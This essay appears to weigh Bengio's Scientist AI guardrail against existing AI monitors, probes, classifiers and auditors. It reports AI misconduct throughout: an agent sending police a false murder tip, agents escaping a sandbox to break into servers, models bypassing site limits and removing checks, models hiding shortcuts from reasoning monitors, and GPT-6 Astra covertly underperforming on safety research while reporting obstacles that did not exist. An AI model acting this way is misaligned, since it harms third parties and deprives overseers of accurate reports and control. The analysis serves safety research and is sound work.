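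Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a game in which an agent chooses among ten levers for up to 25 turns. Each lever has a random set of ten yes-or-no features, and levers with more of the features that the game secretly rewards pay more on average. If a payout is too high, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 games with each guardrail.

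The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected very little and the machine often exploded. In between, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The game had 1,024 possible reward patterns, all equally likely at the start, so the guarantee required an α below about one in 1,000, which is towards the low end of the range, where the agent could do almost nothing.

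In tests, a guardrail that knew the true probability of an explosion prevented nearly all explosions when the limit was strict, but not when it allowed a 10% risk per action. At that risk, 25 actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. Even perfect estimates don't help much if people set the limit for a single action without considering how many actions the agent will take.

The later work still checks actions cautiously but relies less on the most cautious theory. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to fine-tune an existing model to propose explanations and estimate worst-case risks, and later to train a predictor from scratch. The 2026 rule uses the predictor's average over theories and adds caution by lowering the threshold for blocking an action. If the predictor's estimates could be wrong by half a percentage point, a company that wanted to stop any action with a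 risk above 2% would block at an estimated risk of 1.5%. This looks like a sensible response to the experiment, but it gives up the guarantee, and the margin is only as reliable as the estimate of how wrong the predictor can be.

### Why false alarms matter so much

Suppose agents at a company take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail that detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones would catch 95 harmful actions and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 50 would be real. If a person needs five minutes to review each alarm, the reviews would take about 425 hours. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms. Nearly half of all alarms would then be real, and the reviews would take about 16 hours.

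Serious incidents may be much rarer than one in 10,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described a search of roughly 481 million records of its models' work for cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan, which looked for signs of internet access rather than harm, flagged 9.2 million records, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. If Claude had wrongly flagged even 0.01% of the records it reviewed, people would have had 920 more cases to read.

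Calibration limits the number of false alarms. If a calibrated guardrail blocks every action rated as having at least a 1% chance of being harmful, then in the long run at least 1% of the blocked actions will be harmful, so there are at most 99 false alarms for each real one. The company can set the threshold based on its costs. If a harmful action costs $10,000 and a needless block costs $100 in lost time, blocking saves money on average when the risk is above about 1%. The company can also estimate how many harmful actions the guardrail misses, which it could not otherwise see. If the probabilities for all the allowed actions add up to 5, about five of them are probably harmful.

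Without calibration, a threshold has no clear meaning. Suppose a predictor gives harmless actions a 0.51% chance of harm when the true figure is 0.01%. An error of half a percentage point would be tiny in an election forecast, but a guardrail with a limit of 0.5% would block every one of those actions. If the predictor underestimated the risk of dangerous actions just enough to put them below the limit, the guardrail would let them all through. Calibration is also not enough by itself. If 0.01% of actions were harmful, a predictor that gave every action a 0.01% chance of harm would be calibrated but would catch nothing.

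Calibration is also hard to check at such low probabilities. To be 95% confident that actions of some type cause harm no more than once in 10,000, a company would need to see about 30,000 of them with no harmful ones. And if only 100 actions in a million are harmful, a predictor could miss every one of them while being badly wrong on just 0.01% of its questions.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

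A real case gives some idea of what the predictor would have to know. In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page, on a site where Philadelphia police collect tips, was about an unsolved murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model sent the police a message claiming to recall "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page and asking them to get in touch if this was relevant.

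The tip went to spam and no detective saw it. Anthropic found it ten weeks later. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

A predictor checking this action would have needed to know several things about the situation:

- The site was live. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes another case, in which an unreleased model submitted a real government form after losing access to a practice copy.
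- Pressing the button would send the form. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final step, but several times it submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page.
- The message was false. The page didn't describe a suspect, so nobody could have matched the description, and the author was a program that had never stood on the street.

The last point suits the Scientist AI design quite well. A filter given only the message would treat it as an ordinary tip. The predictor would also have a record that an AI model wrote the message during a test, and could estimate how likely it was that the sighting had happened. An ordinary language model with the same information might be able to do this too.

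Even with the same facts and predictions, whether the guardrail blocks the message would still depend on how people define harm. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a detective would spend time on the tip. If the harm is "a detective spends time on this invented sighting", the chance without the tip is close to zero. If that chance is set at a floor of 0.001%, the excess is about 6, so the guardrail blocks the message. But if the harm is "the investigation loses time to a false lead", other tips might already create a 30% chance of it. This tip would raise that to about 30.4%, an excess of only 0.02, so the guardrail would let the message through.

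Anthropic and the police did not agree about the harm either. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) judged that this and the other cases it described had minimal real-world impact. In PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026), police said that people vet every tip before investigators follow it up, but that this did not make it less serious for an AI to pose as someone with knowledge of a murder. On the police's view, sending the message was itself the harm, so the probability of harm was close to 100%.

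Considering several readings of the instructions would probably have helped here. "Destructive" most naturally means damaging a website or its data. But if the predictor gave a 20% chance to a broader reading that includes false police reports, and a 90% chance that the message broke the rule under that reading, the overall chance of a violation would be at least 18%, which is easily high enough to justify stopping and asking someone.

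However, a one-line rule against submitting forms on live websites would also have stopped the tip, using almost no computing power. It would have stopped harmless searches and newsletter sign-ups too, which might have spoiled the test. A predictor, by contrast, could tell the tip from these harmless actions even if nobody had thought of police tips beforehand. Anthropic has since tried its new tools on the actions it described, and they blocked all of them, according to UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*. But those were known cases, and the test doesn't show how many harmless actions the tools would block.

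### Harm in small steps

Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with an excess of 0.5. A guardrail that checks one action at a time, with a threshold of 2, would release them all. Each check compares acting with abstaining at that moment, so its baseline already includes the risk from earlier steps. But together the steps add 5 to the log-odds, which raises a risk of 0.1% to about 13%.

Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a risk budget for the whole period of use. A total budget of 2 would stop the agent at the fourth step. They leave the difficult details to future work. An honest agent working for a week might take thousands of very slightly risky steps and use up any reasonable budget. But resetting the budget each day would allow a patient agent to spread the harm over several days.

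Sometimes steps are dangerous together even though none seems to add any risk on its own. For example, one agent copies a customer list into an empty folder, and the next day another agent makes the folder public. The predictor could identify the danger in the second step if its input included the first. It keeps no memory between questions, so the outer code has to supply the history. When there are many agents, that code has to find the relevant parts of all their histories.

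### Vague definitions of harm

The guardrail's designers have to say what it should prevent. They can do this in ordinary language, and the predictor can allow for more than one meaning, but they can't use it to work out what they ought to care about. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of what to prevent that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that the definition need not be perfect here because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis.

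This reply works better when the predictor is answering people's questions than when it is checking an agent. Nothing in the predictor's training rewards it for finding loopholes in the definition. But developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and an agent that trains or works behind a guardrail will do better if it finds actions that the guardrail allows. Some of these actions will be safer ways to do the job, but others will be harmful in ways the definition doesn't cover.

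The 2024 paper describes a particularly awkward example, in which one theory is that harm is whatever really hurts people and another is that harm is whatever the company's records list as harm. As long as the records are correct, no amount of data can distinguish the two theories. They differ only on actions that interfere with the records, such as deleting customers' complaints. If the predictor gives the first theory a 10% chance and the second 90%, averaging could cut the estimated risk of such an action to a tenth of its true value. Using the most cautious theory instead would give the full figure. A practical solution is to list tampering with records as a harm in its own right, though the designers have to anticipate it.

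### Why the guardrail must match the agent's ability

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, so that the agent can't easily get around it. If an agent writes 2,000 lines of code with a subtle security flaw, a predictor that can't follow the code can't estimate the damage. More computing time per check may help, and they also propose extra defences while the system is running, but neither makes up for knowledge the predictor lacks.

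Checking a plan is sometimes easier than inventing it. Someone who couldn't design a bridge may still notice a missing support. A calibrated predictor would also be uncertain about actions it didn't understand. It might put the code's chance of causing harm at 5% when a more capable predictor would say 0.01%, and the guardrail would block it. So a less capable guardrail could still be safe, as long as it recognised what it didn't understand. But it would block more of the agent's best work as agents improved, and companies would be tempted to raise the limit or switch the guardrail off.

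The greater danger is an action about which the predictor is confident but wrong. A more capable agent is more likely to find one, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour it had disclosed as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. If an agent rewrote a blocked action 100 times, and each version had an independent 1% chance of getting past the guardrail, the chance that at least one got past would be 63%.

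Ending the task at the first block would prevent the agent from trying again, but every false alarm would also end a task. If false alarms were independent, a guardrail that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless actions would stop 39% of harmless 100-step tasks before they finished. At 0.01%, it would stop only 1%. A company can therefore be this strict only if its guardrail rarely blocks harmless actions, which is harder to achieve when the agent models its work more accurately than the guardrail does.

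## What it would add to the monitoring developers already do

If a guardrail must be as capable as the agent it checks, another model of the same generation is the obvious candidate. Developers already use such models to monitor their agents, along with some tools that need much less computing. A non-agentic predictor would therefore add value only by catching what these systems miss, raising fewer false alarms, or using less computing. Its value would also fall if agents behaved better, because any guardrail would have less to catch.

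### Language models that review agents

OpenAI expanded its internal monitoring after a serious failure. In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased model got out of an isolated test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those tests, and outside reviewers later found other gaps in coverage, most of which OpenAI says it has closed. The company described the new system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It has four layers, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* sets out:

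1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, screen the traffic. OpenAI sets them to flag generously. It also passes on a random 5% of what they clear, in case they are missing something.
2. A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests.
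3. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can write and run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the conversation with network logs and other outside records, then decides whether to alert a person.

The most advanced training runs, and employees' use of the coding agent Codex, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model.

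When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with the new monitors running, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents got out, more than 30 hours before the real break-in. This is fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI had studied the incident before improving the system. A live case from September is stronger evidence. During a training run, a model found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But we can't tell from either case how much the system misses, and OpenAI has not published detection rates.

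False alarms already limit what OpenAI can do with its alerts. According to a Spanish-language article, Diario TI's *OpenAI*, only alerts about the most advanced training runs can wake someone at night. Alerts about other traffic reach people only in working hours, and alerts about employees' use of Codex are switched off. A predictor with fewer false alarms would be useful straight away, because OpenAI could send more of its alerts to people.

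Most of this checking happens after the agent has acted, although some critical alerts pause the work automatically. Fifteen minutes is fast enough to catch a break-in that takes 30 hours, but much too slow to stop an agent that deletes a folder in a second. A guardrail that checks each action first would solve this problem, but an ordinary language model could do the same if it was quick enough and cheap enough to run. The advantage comes from checking before the agent acts and has little to do with whether the checker has goals.

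### Classifiers and probes

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, show how small the burden of checking has become. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a system that flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

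Much of the saving comes from linear probes. As a language model processes each piece of text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already calculated the activations in order to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing extra. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over a run of neighbouring words so that one odd word could not condemn a whole conversation.

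If the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model reads it, and the system combines both scores. Because a flag only triggers this second check, developers can make the probe very sensitive without refusing many harmless requests. An earlier version used a small language model instead of the probe and sent about 10% of traffic to the second check.

The final system uses about a fortieth of the computing of a single classifier that reads every exchange. That classifier used about 50% more computing than the 2025 design, so these figures suggest an overhead of around 1%, though the estimate is rough because the systems guarded different models. Testers Anthropic recruited to break the final system spent more than 1,700 hours trying, and none found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

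If a guardrail for agents had the same 0.05% false-positive rate on individual actions, it would interrupt about 5% of harmless 100-step tasks. That would be good enough for a lot of work. To improve on it, LawZero's predictor would have to interrupt fewer harmless tasks or catch more harmful actions.

But Anthropic's figures come from an easier problem. Its staff could write down what counts as help with a weapon and generate training examples. Harmful actions by agents are more varied, and the same command can be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another. A classifier trained on known categories may do badly on a new kind of harm, such as a made-up tip to the police, and a general predictor ought to do better.

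### Auditors that go looking for trouble

Developers also use AI agents to find bad behaviour before they release a model. OpenAI's auditors set a task, watch what the model does, then change the task or its surroundings and try again. *How we measure alignment* reports that the auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests for later models.

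Petri, an open-source tool, works in a similar way. HackerNoon's *Accelerating the Frontier* explains that Petri's auditors can invent tools, simulate their results and rewind a conversation to try a different approach. A judge model then scores each transcript on 36 measures, including some related to deception.

An auditor reduces the number of agents that would try to delete something on a customer's computer, but it does not stop one that tries, so it is only a partial substitute for a guardrail. Its main weakness is that models may recognise an audit as a test and behave differently. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they are being graded heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. An audit can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

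### Agents that need less watching

The simplest substitute for a guardrail is an agent that rarely does anything wrong. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The comparison covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

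The table combines rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with other rates from the same test, reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
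| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

If a guardrail caught 90% of this cheating, Gemini 3.8 Flash would still cheat undetected about 63 times in 1,000 runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra without a guardrail would cheat about 8 times. For this kind of harm, a company would gain more by switching agents than by adding a very good guardrail.

Monitoring would still have some cheating to catch, even if agents rarely cheated. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet temptations to cheat many times a day. An agent that met 100 of them daily and gave in to 0.8% would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once on any given day. An agent that rarely cheats can also be unsafe in other ways. Gray Swan separately tests whether agents follow malicious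 instructions planted in their material. These attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

If agents were never restricted, people would presumably keep using the whole range of them. Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, which release models that anyone can download, all had double-digit cheating rates. A guardrail would do much more for users of these models than for users of the best-behaved ones.

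Cheating may become less common as training improves. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. But CyberScoop reported that cheating did not depend on how capable a model was, and that the researchers thought training methods were to blame. This is fairly encouraging, because developers can change their training methods.

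Training has already greatly reduced deceptive behaviour in tests. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research taught two models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and the improvement may be partly due to the models getting better at recognising tests.

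The kind of training seems to affect how far such improvements carry over to unfamiliar situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas, a situation quite different from giving advice. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories about well-behaved AIs, also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

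Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, who also found training that failed to carry over. Bad behaviour can also generalise. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

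Better training will probably make harmful actions rarer without making them predictable. A developer can't easily tell which unfamiliar situations the training has failed to carry over to. A separate check is most useful in those situations, as long as its own training hasn't failed there too.

### Faults that agent and monitor share

The best argument for a differently trained monitor is that it might make different mistakes. Suppose a company's existing monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. Adding a second monitor that misses only 5%, all of which the existing one also misses, would cut the total missed to 5%. Adding a weaker one that misses 20%, but independently of the existing monitor, would cut the total to 2%. The weaker monitor would therefore be more useful, unless it raised many more false alarms.

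Monitor and agent often come from the same developer, which may train both with similar data and rewards, so the monitor might accept the same shortcuts as the agent. In work by the AI Security Institute, models that had broken the rules to finish a task said that this was wrong less than half the time when users challenged them, according to CyberScoop. A developer can instruct the monitor to report every departure from the rules, even those it considers acceptable. The danger is greatest when nobody has anticipated the shortcut and the monitor has to judge for itself.

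Scientist AI should avoid some of the faults that a monitor can share with the agent it checks, because its developers would not train it to finish tasks or win approval. But it would still share others, because it would learn largely from what people have written. If most manuals wrongly describe a command as harmless, both the agent and Scientist AI may predict that the command is harmless. Even if Scientist AI treated the manuals as claims rather than facts, it would need contrary evidence to doubt them.

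There are cheaper ways to get monitors that make different mistakes. A company could monitor OpenAI's agents with an Anthropic model, or the other way round. Cheating rates differ so much between models that the mistakes they miss as monitors may differ too, though Gray Swan's tests measure how models behave as agents, not how well they judge other agents. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers pick up partly different signals, so combining them works better than using either alone. LawZero's predictor would need to add something beyond these combinations.

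### Do models go easy on themselves?

Developers sometimes ask an agent to check its own work, such as code it has just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge their own actions fairly. Models assessed the same action when it appeared in the user's message and when it appeared in their own earlier output, as if they had just taken it. They tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own.

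An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, covered ten models and 4,500 samples, including ethical dilemmas, factual questions and tasks on a computer. After researchers forced a model to click a link in a fraudulent email, the model rated the click as 20% less risky than when it judged the same click in isolation. If a guardrail underestimated risk by the same proportion, it would estimate a 12% risk as 9.6% and allow the action under a 10% limit.

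This is a good reason not to let an agent approve its own actions in the same conversation, but a much weaker reason to build a new kind of AI. When the researchers removed the cues about who had acted, models were about as strict with text they had actually written as with text from other models. So a developer can avoid most of the problem by presenting the action to the monitor in a fresh conversation. OpenAI already uses a separate reviewer, but gives it the same context as the agent. This could trigger the bias, depending on how OpenAI lays out that context.

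A fresh conversation doesn't help if the monitor can't solve the problem. If a model believes faulty code is correct, it will probably approve that code whoever wrote it. Researchers can mistake this shared fault for favouritism in an experiment, but only a monitor with different knowledge or greater ability would fix it.

In the Scientist AI design, the predictor would receive each action as a record that a particular agent had proposed it. The predictor would have no earlier actions of its own to favor, so it should not show this bias. But a company can get most of this benefit today by changing how it formats the text it gives an ordinary monitor.

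### When written reasoning stops being informative

Monitors rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they act. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often stated that they intended to cheat, which made it easy for another model to catch them. When researchers penalised such statements, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models learned to hide their intentions.

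Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. After the change, a monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would have missed more than a third of them.

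Developers can avoid this mistake. When one of OpenAI's monitors flags something during training, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged so that the model gains nothing by hiding the flagged behaviour. That may not be enough, because OpenAI says recent models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now treats monitorability as something to measure before release. Monitorability is how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

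If an agent's action looks harmless and its reasoning contains no warning, a non-agentic predictor would have as little evidence as any other monitor. It would judge the action itself and treat the agent's explanation only as a claim, but a developer can instruct an ordinary model to do the same.

Tools that read internal activity may do better here, because they can find things the model has not written down. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an Anthropic method that translates a model's activations into plain English. When Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 tests, the translations in ten of them showed signs that the model recognised it was being tested more than 5% of the time. In most of the tests, the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned this.

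Probes can also help train agents. The journalist Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the startup Goodfire used them to penalise models for looking at an answer file they had been told not to open. Goodfire has tried the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones. An obvious risk is that models trained this way would learn to avoid setting off the probe, much as Google's model stopped mentioning its shortcuts.

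Only people with access to a model's internals can use probes on it. A hospital that rents an agent over the internet usually sees only what the agent writes and does, so it usually can't use probes, but it could still run an outside guardrail. LawZero's predictor therefore has less competition at the hospital than inside OpenAI or Anthropic. Its main competitors would be other language models and the monitoring that the agent's developer provides to customers.

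### The case that existing tools are enough

Many existing monitors are already close to non-agentic. A classifier takes in text and returns a number, and it is trained to match fixed labels. Developers do choose between versions after people have tried to break them, which a strict reading of consequence invariance would forbid, but it is hard to see how this would give a weapons filter a hidden plan. Anthropic's larger classifiers raise a stronger objection because they are built from Claude Haiku models, which have already been through reinforcement learning and may keep some habits from it. Even so, a classifier that returns one number about one subject has very little room to pursue a goal. The absence of goals therefore adds little to the case for LawZero's system if a classifier that takes little compute offers nearly the same thing. The system's advantage would have to come from being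 general and well calibrated.

Gaps in where developers run their monitors may also be a bigger problem than the monitors themselves. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection that predates the Hugging Face break-in, includes 25 cases in which agents both overreached and deceived. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. The Hugging Face incident fits this pattern because OpenAI's monitors were not running where it began. If coverage is the main problem, developers would gain more by using their existing monitors everywhere than by waiting for better ones.

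A list of known incidents can't settle this, however, because it leaves out whatever nobody noticed. When NIST, the US standards agency, used an AI tool to search old test transcripts for cheating, people confirmed each case of successful cheating it reported but could not rule out that it had missed others.

Good monitoring may also require a system that acts. OpenAI's investigating agent decides which records to read and what code to run, and a predictor that relies on the evidence it is given could miss what the agent would find. A recent case shows how useful active investigation can be. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra working less effectively on safety research. The model added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. Its written reasoning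 usually contained no obvious decision to do this, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not flag it.

OpenAI confirmed the problem by giving Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. One of the researchers said there was no evidence of a strategy, and that the model might have treated the tasks as suspicious and avoided refusing openly.

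A predictor that judged one session at a time would probably have missed this too, because each session looked like ordinary poor work. It might have helped to ask the predictor how much Astra should normally achieve, then compare its answer with the results of many sessions. But people or agents would still have had to suspect a pattern and collect the sessions.

This suggests that an agent could investigate and the predictor could weigh what it finds. The predictor would receive the agent's report as a set of claims, some of which logs could confirm. The outer code in Bengio's design can already search databases and run tools, so this seems possible. But the predictor would have a smaller job, and the quality of the monitoring would depend partly on an agent that might have faults of its own.

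### The missing comparison

No one has directly compared a Scientist AI predictor with existing monitors, because no full predictor exists. Researchers could learn a lot from a smaller experiment in which they turn copies of one pretrained language model into three monitors. One copy would get ordinary further training and a carefully written prompt. Another would be trained as a classifier on labelled examples of agents' actions. The third would be trained on contextualised data with LawZero's objective. Researchers would also test an ordinary monitor from a different developer, to see how much anyone could gain just by using another company's model.

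All four would see the same actions and use the same computing power for each check. The researchers would also have to put equal effort into tuning each one. OpenAI found that monitors based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught more than those based on two related models, but acknowledged that this was partly because it had written the prompt for Sol.

The actions should come from real incidents and from audits, and people should establish which ones did harm. The researchers should leave some kinds of harm out of all the training data they control, because a guardrail for general agents has to cope with new ones. Some of the agents should come from the same pretrained model as the monitors, and others from different models. If ordinary monitors did worse on agents related to them and LawZero's version did not, that would be good evidence that its training avoids shared faults.

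The researchers would set every monitor to flag the same small share of harmless actions, such as 0.05%, and count how many harmful ones each monitor caught. To have an 80% chance of telling a 95% detection rate from a 90% one, they would need about 430 harmful actions for each monitor. Telling a false alarm rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1% would take about 47,000 harmless actions for each monitor. The harmless actions would be easy to find in a large company's records, but the harmful ones would take much more work.

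The most informative number would be the share of the ordinary monitor's misses that each of the others caught. If LawZero's version and the monitor from another developer each caught 40% of them, mostly the same ones, a company could get the benefit by buying a second ordinary model. If LawZero's version caught many that no other monitor did, especially among the new kinds of harm, its training would add something companies can't yet buy. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because a predictor trained from scratch might still do better.

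## What it could contribute to alignment research

Scientist AI could help alignment researchers build agents that depend less on monitors and guardrails to limit harm. Researchers could ask the finished system questions, and methods that LawZero develops along the way might improve ordinary agents even if the system is never finished.

### An adviser with nothing to gain

Bengio and colleagues (2025) hope that Scientist AI could help researchers find out whether a reliably safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. A company could ask its best agent instead. But if that agent had goals of its own, it might propose a successor that shared them, perhaps by writing code with a back door that no reviewer could find. A predictor without goals would have no reason to mislead anyone about the design.

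This is a good reason not to rely on an agent's answer about whether a design is safe, provided the predictor is honest. But even an honest predictor may be uncertain. Its training data would contain no records of superintelligent agents, so it might estimate a 40% chance that a design is safe and provide little else. That estimate would still be more useful than a confident wrong answer, because it would make a company more likely to look for another design.

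Something other than the predictor would have to propose the designs. Suppose agents propose 10,000, of which ten are safe. If the predictor gives its top rating to all ten and mistakenly to 1% of the others, about 110 designs get the top rating, and only ten of them are safe. A predictor calibrated on designs of this kind would give each of the 110 about a 9% chance of being safe, but it would need information about how the agents had found them.

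The answer is also useful only if someone can act on it. If the predictor showed that one training method was dangerous, a company could switch to another. If it showed that no known method was safe, the natural response would be for every company to stop, but without restrictions nothing would force them to. A cautious company could stop while its competitors carried on. On the other hand, Bengio and colleagues suggest that people may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a dangerous one. That need would probably be greater if nobody restricted agents.

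### Forecasting researchers or judging facts

The idea of asking a predictor for alignment advice is older than Scientist AI. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues proposed having a language model predict what human alignment researchers would write. A user would give the model the start of a document, and it would predict the rest.

Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution. This may well have been a good prediction, since few papers with that title would contain one. When the document was presented as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model at least appeared to attempt a solution. But it was unclear whether this was its best attempt or just a prediction of what such a report would look like.

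A user can specify only what someone might observe, such as a document with a certain title, and not that the solution in it works. Asking for a paper from 2050 might produce better research, but a hostile AI might have written it. A complete solution written today would be so surprising that the model might infer that a hostile AI had tricked everyone. Hubinger and colleagues preferred to have the model predict people working without AI, which is harder to arrange now that agents do part of the research.

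Scientist AI is supposed to overcome this limit. A researcher could ask for the probability that a method works, rather than for a document claiming that it does. But if the network treated "this method works" as equivalent to "alignment researchers say this method works", its answers would be much like those in the 2023 proposal.

### Will this training change make a model deceptive?

Suppose a developer's raters dislike long reports, so the developer plans to reward its agent for writing shorter ones. A safety researcher worries that the agent will learn to leave out its failures. With invented figures, the researcher could use the predictor like this:

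1. The researcher turns the worry into a statement that will be true or false. "The change makes the agent deceptive" is too vague, so the researcher asks about "after this training, the agent will report success on more than 5% of the tasks it fails".
2. The outer code adds the context. Logs of earlier training runs count as facts, but the engineers' opinions of the change count only as claims.
3. The explainer proposes a statement that bears on the answer: "raters give higher scores to reports that leave out failures". The predictor puts the chance of this at 60%. If it is true, the agent has a 50% chance of passing the 5% mark, and if it is false, a 10% chance. The overall figure is 34%.
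4. The researcher asks the same question about leaving the training as it is, and the answer is 8%.
5. The outer code checks that releasing the answers wouldn't raise the risk of harm too much, then releases them along with the explainer's statement.

The researcher can now design a test to run before anyone trains the agent, in which raters compare 200 pairs of reports that differ only in whether they mention a failure. If the raters clearly prefer the reports that leave failures out, the estimate rises to 50%, and the developer should probably drop the change or have the raters check the work itself. If they clearly have no such preference, the estimate falls to 10%, close to the figure for doing nothing.

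Researchers could also find out how far to trust such forecasts. If a calibrated predictor gave 100 separate predictions of 30%, about 21 to 39 of them would normally come true.

Researchers could most easily verify the predictor's advice on questions they could eventually answer without it. People worry most about whether an agent will deceive its developers when it is sure that nobody is testing it, and an answer to that question is much harder to check. No ordinary test settles it, so the predictor would have few past cases to learn from and researchers would have few results to compare with its forecasts.

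### Agents already do much of the research

The substitute for a Scientist AI adviser is an agent that does the research itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

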